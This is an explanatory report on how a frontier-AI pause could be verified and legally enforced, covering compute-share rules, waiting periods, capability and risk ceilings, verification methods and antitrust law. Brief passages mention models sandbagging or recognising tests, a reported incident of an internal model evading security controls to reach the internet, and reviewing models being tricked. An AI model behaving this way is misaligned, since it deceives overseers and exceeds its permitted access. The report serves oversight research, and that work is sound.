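### Rules about what the chips do

In August, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government. The simplest would require frontier companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. An inspector would look for jobs that no outside customer ordered. A training job of any size would be a breach, so nobody would have to count FLOP or decide where one run ends and the next begins. The group thinks the government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, but recommends it only as a stopgap.

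The term "outside customer" is ambiguous, because an outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and send it back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers. Companies could still stockpile data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The rule would also stop safety experiments. A literal reading might even forbid the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, so a careful draft would exempt them.

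A second option allows some research to resume. A company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and devote at least 25 percent to published safety research or to safety nonprofits, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would check the split, and the government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were growing. In its modeling, the group assumes that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly.

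### Telling safety research from capability research

The 25 percent floor would achieve little if companies could meet it by relabeling ordinary research, and an auditor would often struggle to detect this. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Tests that expose a model's weaknesses also show its developer what to train next. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and ordinary research. A company will usually know more about a project's purpose than its auditor does.

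The group's solution is to make companies publish the work. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for the chips itself and share the results with all its competitors, so it would gain little by cheating. An auditor also needs much less judgment to check that a company published a project than to decide what the project was for.

If companies had to publish everything, they would probably keep their best production code out of safety experiments, and the experiments would reveal less about their newest models. The group therefore proposes that companies publish all results and most code, with exceptions for code that reveals details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an auditor for further redactions. The auditor would have access to the full records and would make sure that any capability gains were still made public. The floor would start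 at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the arrangement was working.

Publishing the research removes a company's private advantage, but it could also give every competitor a capability gain that speeds up the whole field, including developers that never joined the pause. The group also considers keeping the research private and having auditors confirm that it concerned safety and estimate how much it could improve the company's frontier models. This would prevent publication from spreading capability gains, but it requires judgments that publication makes unnecessary.

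In November, two of the group's researchers proposed another way to define capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This settles the mixed cases, although the researchers admit that they have no precise definition and that many edge cases remain. Each company would disclose how it had divided its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

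A companion post with the same title, by Larsen and Dean (2026), adds a cap on the capabilities share, using 15 percent as an example. In their illustration of a company under no restriction, the share is 64 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

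### A company with 100,000 chips

Suppose a company with 100,000 identical chips accepts the 70/25 rule.

| Share of compute | Chips | Permitted use | Records that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 70,000 | Serving outside customers | Customer accounts that the company controls; customer data in a training set |
| At least 25% | 25,000 | Published safety research | Jobs with no matching publication; code withheld without approval |
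| At most 5% | 5,000 | Anything else, including training new models | Training and other internal jobs that exceed 5% in total |

The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would supply much of this evidence. For every job, the company would record who ran it, when, on which type of chip and for how many chip-hours. The entry for a research job would also identify the code and data and link to any jobs it started. The entry for a job serving customers would identify the model and record whether the results fed into training.

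Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the company reports that 71 percent went to customers, 25 percent to safety research and 4 percent to everything else. The auditor then finds that a customer account with 2 percent of the total belongs to a subsidiary that produces training data for the company. Moving those 672,000 chip-hours to "everything else" changes the shares to 69, 25 and 6 percent, which breaks both the 70 percent floor for customers and the 5 percent limit on everything else.

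The agreement also has to specify whether its floors apply to idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 7 percent of compute is idle because of downtime, spares and new equipment. If the floors apply to every chip the company has, a company with 100,000 chips can't comply, because it needs 95,000 for customers and safety research and only 93,000 are working. If the floors apply only to chips in use, the company could benefit from reporting busy chips as idle, so the auditor also needs a way to check that those chips are idle.

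The accounting period also matters, because a 5 percent allowance is enough to run all 100,000 chips for about 17 hours if it is counted over two weeks, but for 18 days if it is counted over a year. With annual accounting, a company could use its whole allowance in January, and nobody could establish a breach of the floors until much later in the year. At the training speed assumed earlier, the 5 percent share can perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so the rule also caps training fairly tightly.

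Such a small allowance is hard to verify. Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could reach about 6,000 chips, which is more than this company may use for capabilities. Some of the uncertainty comes from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts. The 15 percent cap would permit more capabilities research, but an auditor could detect a large violation of it with more confidence.

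### Rules about the age of models

Under the AI Futures Project's third option, companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. With a nine-month limit, a company would be in breach if it used a six-month-old model to design an experiment to improve that model's successor. An inspector would need to know when each model finished training and how the company had been using the newer ones internally.

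The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest one. People who doubt that AI can greatly speed up its own development would have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow progress very little. Models would probably also reach the public before companies could use them for research.

Inspectors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A new model that corrects an engineer's expense report doesn't count, but one that debugs a training program probably does. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, though it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Lifland points out that the auditor also needs a full account of the company's chips, because a forbidden model could run on any chip missing from the records.

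A model's age also has no clear starting point, because developers often keep training a model after they begin using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights of a saved version of the model. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't later substitute a newer version. The waiting period would begin the day the auditor received the hash. It would last 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. During that time, the developer could use the saved version only for safety testing, but could keep training the model.

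elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a compute cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Politics aside, they would prefer to have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

### Anthropic's speed limit

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a shorter version of the same rule. He calls it a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. It would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it substantially. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

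An inspector could check most of Anthropic's own 14-day version using the date training ended and a log of the model's internal use. But the wait, in the wording Häggström quotes, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models those are. It could also describe a mixed project as safety research.

The delay in pretraining is easier to check, because pretraining a frontier model takes far more than a few spare chips. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is using the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident caused the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others. It will extend the delay if it is not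 satisfied with its progress by January.

Other research continued during the delay, which greatly reduces the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

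*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so they don't independently support Lifland's figures.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments is binding. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model evaded security controls and gained unauthorized internet access.

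### A ceiling on measured capability

An agreement could limit what companies' models can do rather than how the companies work. According to Lotz, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become on the same day Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to cross common thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

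Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. An inspector could check compliance by running each company's model on the same hidden text, and a perplexity below the agreed limit would be a breach.

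Pachocki himself names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it seem weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worth including in a larger agreement.

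A broader test would be harder to game in this way. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, plus some private tests that developers can't prepare for. A developer might still train a model to underperform on these tests, which is called sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could probably expose this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and checking the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

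Scher is more doubtful. No one can yet reliably establish the most that a model can do, and models are getting better at recognizing tests. A low score therefore can't prove that a company complied, though a high one can prompt an investigation. Developers also can't predict a model's abilities precisely before training, so a company might cross the ceiling by accident. The agreement would have to say whether the company must then delete the model, put it in secure storage or only keep it from customers.

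### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk directly. Several outside assessors, with access similar to an employee's, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. The company would be in breach if a weighted average of their estimates exceeded the legal maximum. The group gives about 1 percent per company per month as an example of a maximum.

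That figure comes from a hypothetical case. The assessors believe that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take a year and a half at full speed, and that the risk of an AI takeover would be 75 percent. They think regulation could reduce that risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The group calls the limit "enormously high". For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

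Inspectors would examine the company's safeguards and its plans for emergencies, such as a model that turned out more capable than expected. But nobody can verify the final risk estimate. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, so the company is in breach. If the third assessor had said 1.7 percent, the average would have been just under 1 percent, and the company could have carried on. No later event is likely to show which estimate was right. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could look for assessors who would give higher numbers to a company it disliked.

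In August, the group's best guess at the ideal regulation was a well-run version of this system, because it rewards a company for making its work safer as well as for slowing down. In a December essay, Lifland preferred caps on research compute to rules that block a model until its safeguards improve. That preference seems right for a near-term pause, because auditors who disagree about chip-hours can check the same record.

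### Ways to verify limits on research

Most of these terms require an inspector to know what research a company is doing. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cataloged 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, without deciding which research to forbid. His setting is an international agreement, so some of the methods require state powers. They fall into four groups:

- Eight concern secret projects and include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.
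- Twelve apply to organizations that declare themselves to the inspectors. They include resident auditors, AI review of research code, advance registration of research plans, and records that inspectors can request.
- Five check how declared chips are being used, for example by examining training code for new methods or screening AI conversations for forbidden research.
- Three aim to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or from spreading.

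Five of the 28, including all of the last group, would give others more confidence that signatories were complying, although they are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher considers whistleblowers, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed staff statements the easiest methods to introduce. At least five employees from different divisions might periodically sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Staff statements would cost little, but Scher thinks they would fail against a highly competent cheater. Resident auditors also have a precedent, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

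Automated review of code and AI use could eventually be the best way to monitor declared organizations, and it could protect trade secrets by reporting only possible violations. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in their code, but inspectors would need proof that the review covered everything and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. Checking how chips are used needs the most additional research.

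Secret data centers are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis. A hidden project currently needs experts as well as chips, and Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Automation could make the problem worse, because a hidden project will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

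## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to pause

Precise terms and good records make a pause easier to enforce, but they also make it easier to prove that competing companies agreed to hold back their products. American antitrust law forbids many such agreements. Fear of antitrust suits may already have limited cooperation on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests the companies may have worried that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators.

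### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to agreements that restrain competition unreasonably. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that the restraint was unreasonable. A company that independently decides to stop training AI models does not violate section 1, because it has not made an agreement with another company.

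Courts judge most agreements by their effects, under a standard called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helped competition. The court then weighs the harm against the benefit and considers whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means the court does not consider justifications for them.

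Suppose customers sue the three companies that agreed to a six-month cap on training runs. Under the rule of reason, the customers would have to show that the pause left them with worse or more expensive models than competition would have produced. If the agreement were illegal per se, they would not have to show this. They would mainly have to prove that the companies made the agreement and that it cost the customers money.

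Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause risks being treated as illegal per se. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, and he includes agreements to limit product development. The companies could reply that they would sell as much as before, and a rule reserving 70 percent of compute for customers might even increase their sales. But a subscriber who pays $20 a month for a model that improves more slowly is getting less for the money. The Justice Department challenged a similar agreement in 1969, when it sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether such an agreement is illegal per se.

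Courts are also reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements without examining them. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to condemn joint licensing of music in this way. A pause for safety is unfamiliar enough that the companies would have a reasonable chance of being judged under the rule of reason, but their lawyers could not promise it.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. In Felstead's analysis of the coordinated pausing scheme, purely voluntary pauses raise little concern, while a formal agreement among the developers raises the most. If each developer instead signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for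 cheating) are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

### Whether safety can be a defense

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would need to show a benefit that the court may consider. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred members from competing on price for a job. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

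The engineers' argument closely resembles the argument for a pause, which is that companies in a race will cut corners on safety. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably bars courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. The expert also worries that if safety can justify an agreement, whatever other social goals are in fashion could too. Several other contributors think the rule of reason can already allow genuine safety cooperation.

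They may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. If developers agree on a common test for dangerous behavior, customers can compare models more easily and may buy more of them, which benefits competition. A pause mostly protects people who aren't customers. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on third parties. The Court's remark about dangerous goods leaves little room for that argument. A short pause over a specific defect would probably be easier to defend in court than a six-month halt to all large training runs, since the companies could at least tie it to the quality of a particular product.

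Sports leagues have a defense that AI companies lack. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to colleges' joint limits on televised football because teams cannot stage a season without agreeing on some restraints, though the colleges still lost. AI companies already build and sell models without such agreements, so they can hardly argue that their product requires a pause.

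### Penalty clauses between rivals

If one of the three companies breaks the pause and refuses to pay the agreed penalty, the other two have to sue to collect it, and the company can argue in its defense that the agreement was illegal. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into union benefit funds according to how much coal it bought from producers outside the union's agreement. It stopped paying and argued that the promise violated antitrust and labor law. The Supreme Court held that a court must consider that kind of defense before enforcing a contract.

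Private arbitration would not get around this, because the winner needs a court order to collect from a company that refuses to pay. A court might enforce lawful parts of the agreement that it could separate from the rest, such as a duty to admit an auditor. But if the penalty for training is void, a company that cheats has little to lose under the agreement except its rivals' future cooperation.

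If the two honest companies sued, they would also put the terms of their agreement on the public record, where their customers could use them in an antitrust suit. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. A penalty clause between rivals could therefore be useless against a company that cheats and still be expensive for every company that signed it.

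### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal district court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, six days after the companies' leaders endorsed slower progress. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress and so made subscriptions less valuable.

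Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the agreement when he said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

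The plaintiffs also cite the companies' caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they present as proof of intent. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

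The companies' most likely defense is that four people made similar statements without agreeing to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because parallel conduct alone is not enough. Each company had its own reasons to talk about safety after the summer's hacking incidents. The September statements were too vague to enforce, which may now help the companies in court because it is hard to say what they would have agreed to.

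The plaintiffs can point out that the law does not require a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and demanding restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were in contact, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without discussing the pace of development.

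The plaintiffs want a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction. For example, if 20 million subscribers had each paid $20 a month for six months, they would have paid $2.4 billion. If a jury decided that the slowdown had made the service worth 5 percent less, the damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million. Companies of this size could afford that, but an injunction would matter more to a future pause, because a court could forbid them to coordinate their pace at all. The press has so far reported the complaint but no ruling on it.

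### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some of the coordination useful for pacing was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He argued that by coordinating, developers could gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the country's lead. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that the government would not have to take part in the companies' discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

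A waiver that lets companies discuss dangerous capabilities might not cover a pause, so two companies could talk under its protection and still violate section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to stop training. The Justice Department can decide not to sue, but it has no general power to exempt companies from the Act or to stop customers from suing, so a full exemption has to come from Congress.

Some senators had been working on an antitrust exemption before the essay appeared. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill. Legislators often add such provisions to this bill because Congress regards it as must-pass. However, the plaintiffs in *Buist* point out that Congress had enacted no exemption when they sued.

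Three days after the essay, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said at an event at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson did not name Anthropic. He said that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy.

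The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competitors. Law360 describes the exemption that AI companies have sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike Amodei's "narrow waiver". The charge fits costly regulations better than a pause, because smaller companies could catch up if only the leading ones stopped training. But a loosely written exemption could also cover talks about prices or release dates, which would benefit the leading companies.

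Some critics doubt that the companies need an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse" and instead propose a structure for safety talks that the companies could use until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the government to explain what the current law allows. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that Congress would write a coherent exemption. A third preferred regulation imposed in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves. At least one was open to a formal exemption.

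Felstead takes a position between the critics and the companies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. Requiring a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, would keep the amendment narrow. He would model an exemption for sharing information about risks on the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange data on cyber threats.

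He also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to restore their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more willing to issue guidance than an exemption. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the question. They could use guidance to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause, though the guidance would not bind a judge hearing a customer's lawsuit.

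### What companies can do lawfully

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for testing and research, but fewer of the available routes would let companies hold one another to a pause.

| Route | Could it bind competitors to pause? | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
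|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | No | Strong if there is really no agreement |
| Standard setting | Not if following the standard is optional | Partial |
| Business review letter | Only if the underlying agreement is lawful | None |
| Section 708 agreement | Possibly, with government approval | A defense to antitrust claims |
| Petitioning government | No | Strong for the petition itself |
| Pause required by statute | Yes, through the law | Strong for what the law requires |

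Each company can decide for itself to stop training and can announce the decision. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. Conditional promises are legally riskier. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and a competitor could read that as an offer. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had said on a public call with investors how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The commission can act against such an offer even if nobody accepts it.

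OpenAI's charter raises a similar question. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist. Felstead thinks the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. He also notes that the charter is too vague for anyone to know when the promise would apply.

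**Standard setting.** An independent body could publish a standard for testing frontier models, and each company could decide whether to follow it. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason, and a 2004 law limits damages against standards organizations, but not against the companies that take part. The process has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. A standard on how to test a model before release would be fairly safe from antitrust challenge, but one that told every developer to stop training would look like a pause agreement.

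Companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter on whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter gives the department's current view but does not bind customers or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. The companies would have to write down specific terms before asking, which they have not yet done in public. One of the Chamber's contributors wanted "prompt (!)" replies, and speed would matter for a pause meant to begin within weeks.

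Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the president, or an official acting for the president, bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The president must first find that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the rules and the agreement's terms have a defense against antitrust suits, including suits by customers. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

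The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic, and has long used it for shipping. Those agreements helped get more goods to where the government needed them. A pause would hold a product back, so supporters of a pause would have to argue that the restraint itself protected the country, perhaps from AI agents that attack infrastructure. They would also need a willing president. The attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission before making the required finding. Ferguson was the chair when he voiced his suspicions.

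The president's signature on the White House Accord does not by itself give the companies this protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and gone along with their program to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not give them immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress prescribed. The AI companies would face the same difficulty if the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards turned into talks about slowing down.

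**Petitioning government.** Competitors may jointly ask for a law that would restrict them all. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) by protecting railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Even the plaintiffs in *Buist* accept that the AI companies may lobby for regulation or for an exemption. But the companies cannot lawfully agree to stop training in order to pressure Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They got the raise, but the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se.

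**A pause required by statute.** If a federal law ordered developers to stop at a given threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring by doing so. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would make pacing a legal requirement. The companies would still have to avoid private agreements that went beyond what the law required.

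### European competition law

A pause among American companies could also fall under European Union law if it affected customers there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Because the companies agreed to hold back technology they already had, the case is a closer precedent for a pause than an ordinary price-fixing case.

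European law does have an explicit exception. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. This gives companies a stronger argument than *Professional Engineers* does, but a pause fits the exception awkwardly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the EU's regulation on joint research, which counts a "quicker launch" of new products among the benefits to consumers. Companies that paused would launch products later and would have to show that the gain in safety made up for the delay. If they failed, Article 101 would make the prohibited terms void, and a penalty clause that depended on those terms would be no easier to enforce in Europe than in the United States.

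## Existing laws that can make a promise binding

A company that makes its promise to someone other than a rival avoids most of the antitrust problem, but somebody still needs a legal right to enforce the promise. David Sacks has argued that existing laws would punish AI companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

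Suppose a company announces on its website on January 1, 2027, that it will pause for six months, training no model larger than its current one. In March, it quietly starts a larger run. The run injures nobody, and customers may eventually get a better product from it. Courts mostly compensate people for losses, and it is hard to identify anyone who lost something here.

| Body of law | Who could act | Usual remedy | Could it stop the run? |
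|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever received the promise | Money | Yes, if a court grants an injunction |
| Deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, some customers | An order against misleading statements | Probably not |
| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | Money | Almost certainly not |
| Corporate and charity law | Directors and those who appoint them, some shareholders, attorneys general | New directors or a court order | Yes, mainly through the board |
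| California and New York AI laws | State attorneys general | Fines | Neither law provides for it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines and limits on sales in Europe | Only indirectly |

### Contracts with customers, investors or a trustee

A contract requires an exchange, and a company's public announcement of a pause usually doesn't qualify because nobody gave the company anything in return. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A nonprofit that hired 50 people to study the company's current model during the pause might recover its costs this way, but it would struggle to get a court order stopping the training.

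A large customer could insist on writing the pause into its contract. If the company broke the pause, the customer could claim enough money to put it in the position it would have been in had the company kept its word. That amount would be roughly zero, since the customer would still receive the service it paid for. Agreeing on a huge payment in advance wouldn't help, because American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

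Investors could make the pause a condition of their funding and withhold the next installment after a breach. But they own part of the company, so they would benefit from any lead it gained by cheating, and they could waive the condition whenever they liked.

An injunction, which is a court order to do something or refrain from it, would be more useful than money. Courts are reluctant to make people perform complicated work but more willing to stop them from doing what they promised not to do. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English court would not force the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing at the theater that had hired her, but forbade her to sing at a rival one. An order enforcing a promise not to train would resemble the second kind. An American judge asked to halt the run in March would consider whether the plaintiff was likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could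 not repair, and how an order would affect the company and the public.

The best plaintiff would be someone who wants the pause and gains nothing from the race. A company could sign a contract with an independent trustee, give the trustee the right to inspect its training records, and agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware courts often give weight to such an agreement when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The company could also deposit $5 billion with the trustee, who would return it in July if the company had kept the pause and give it to charity if it hadn't. The trustee then wouldn't have to collect from a company that refused to pay. A court might still strike down the forfeiture as a penalty, so the injunction is probably the safer remedy.

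No leading developer has announced a contract like this. If several developers signed identical contracts with one trustee, some of the antitrust risk would return.

### The ban on deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, deception has three elements:

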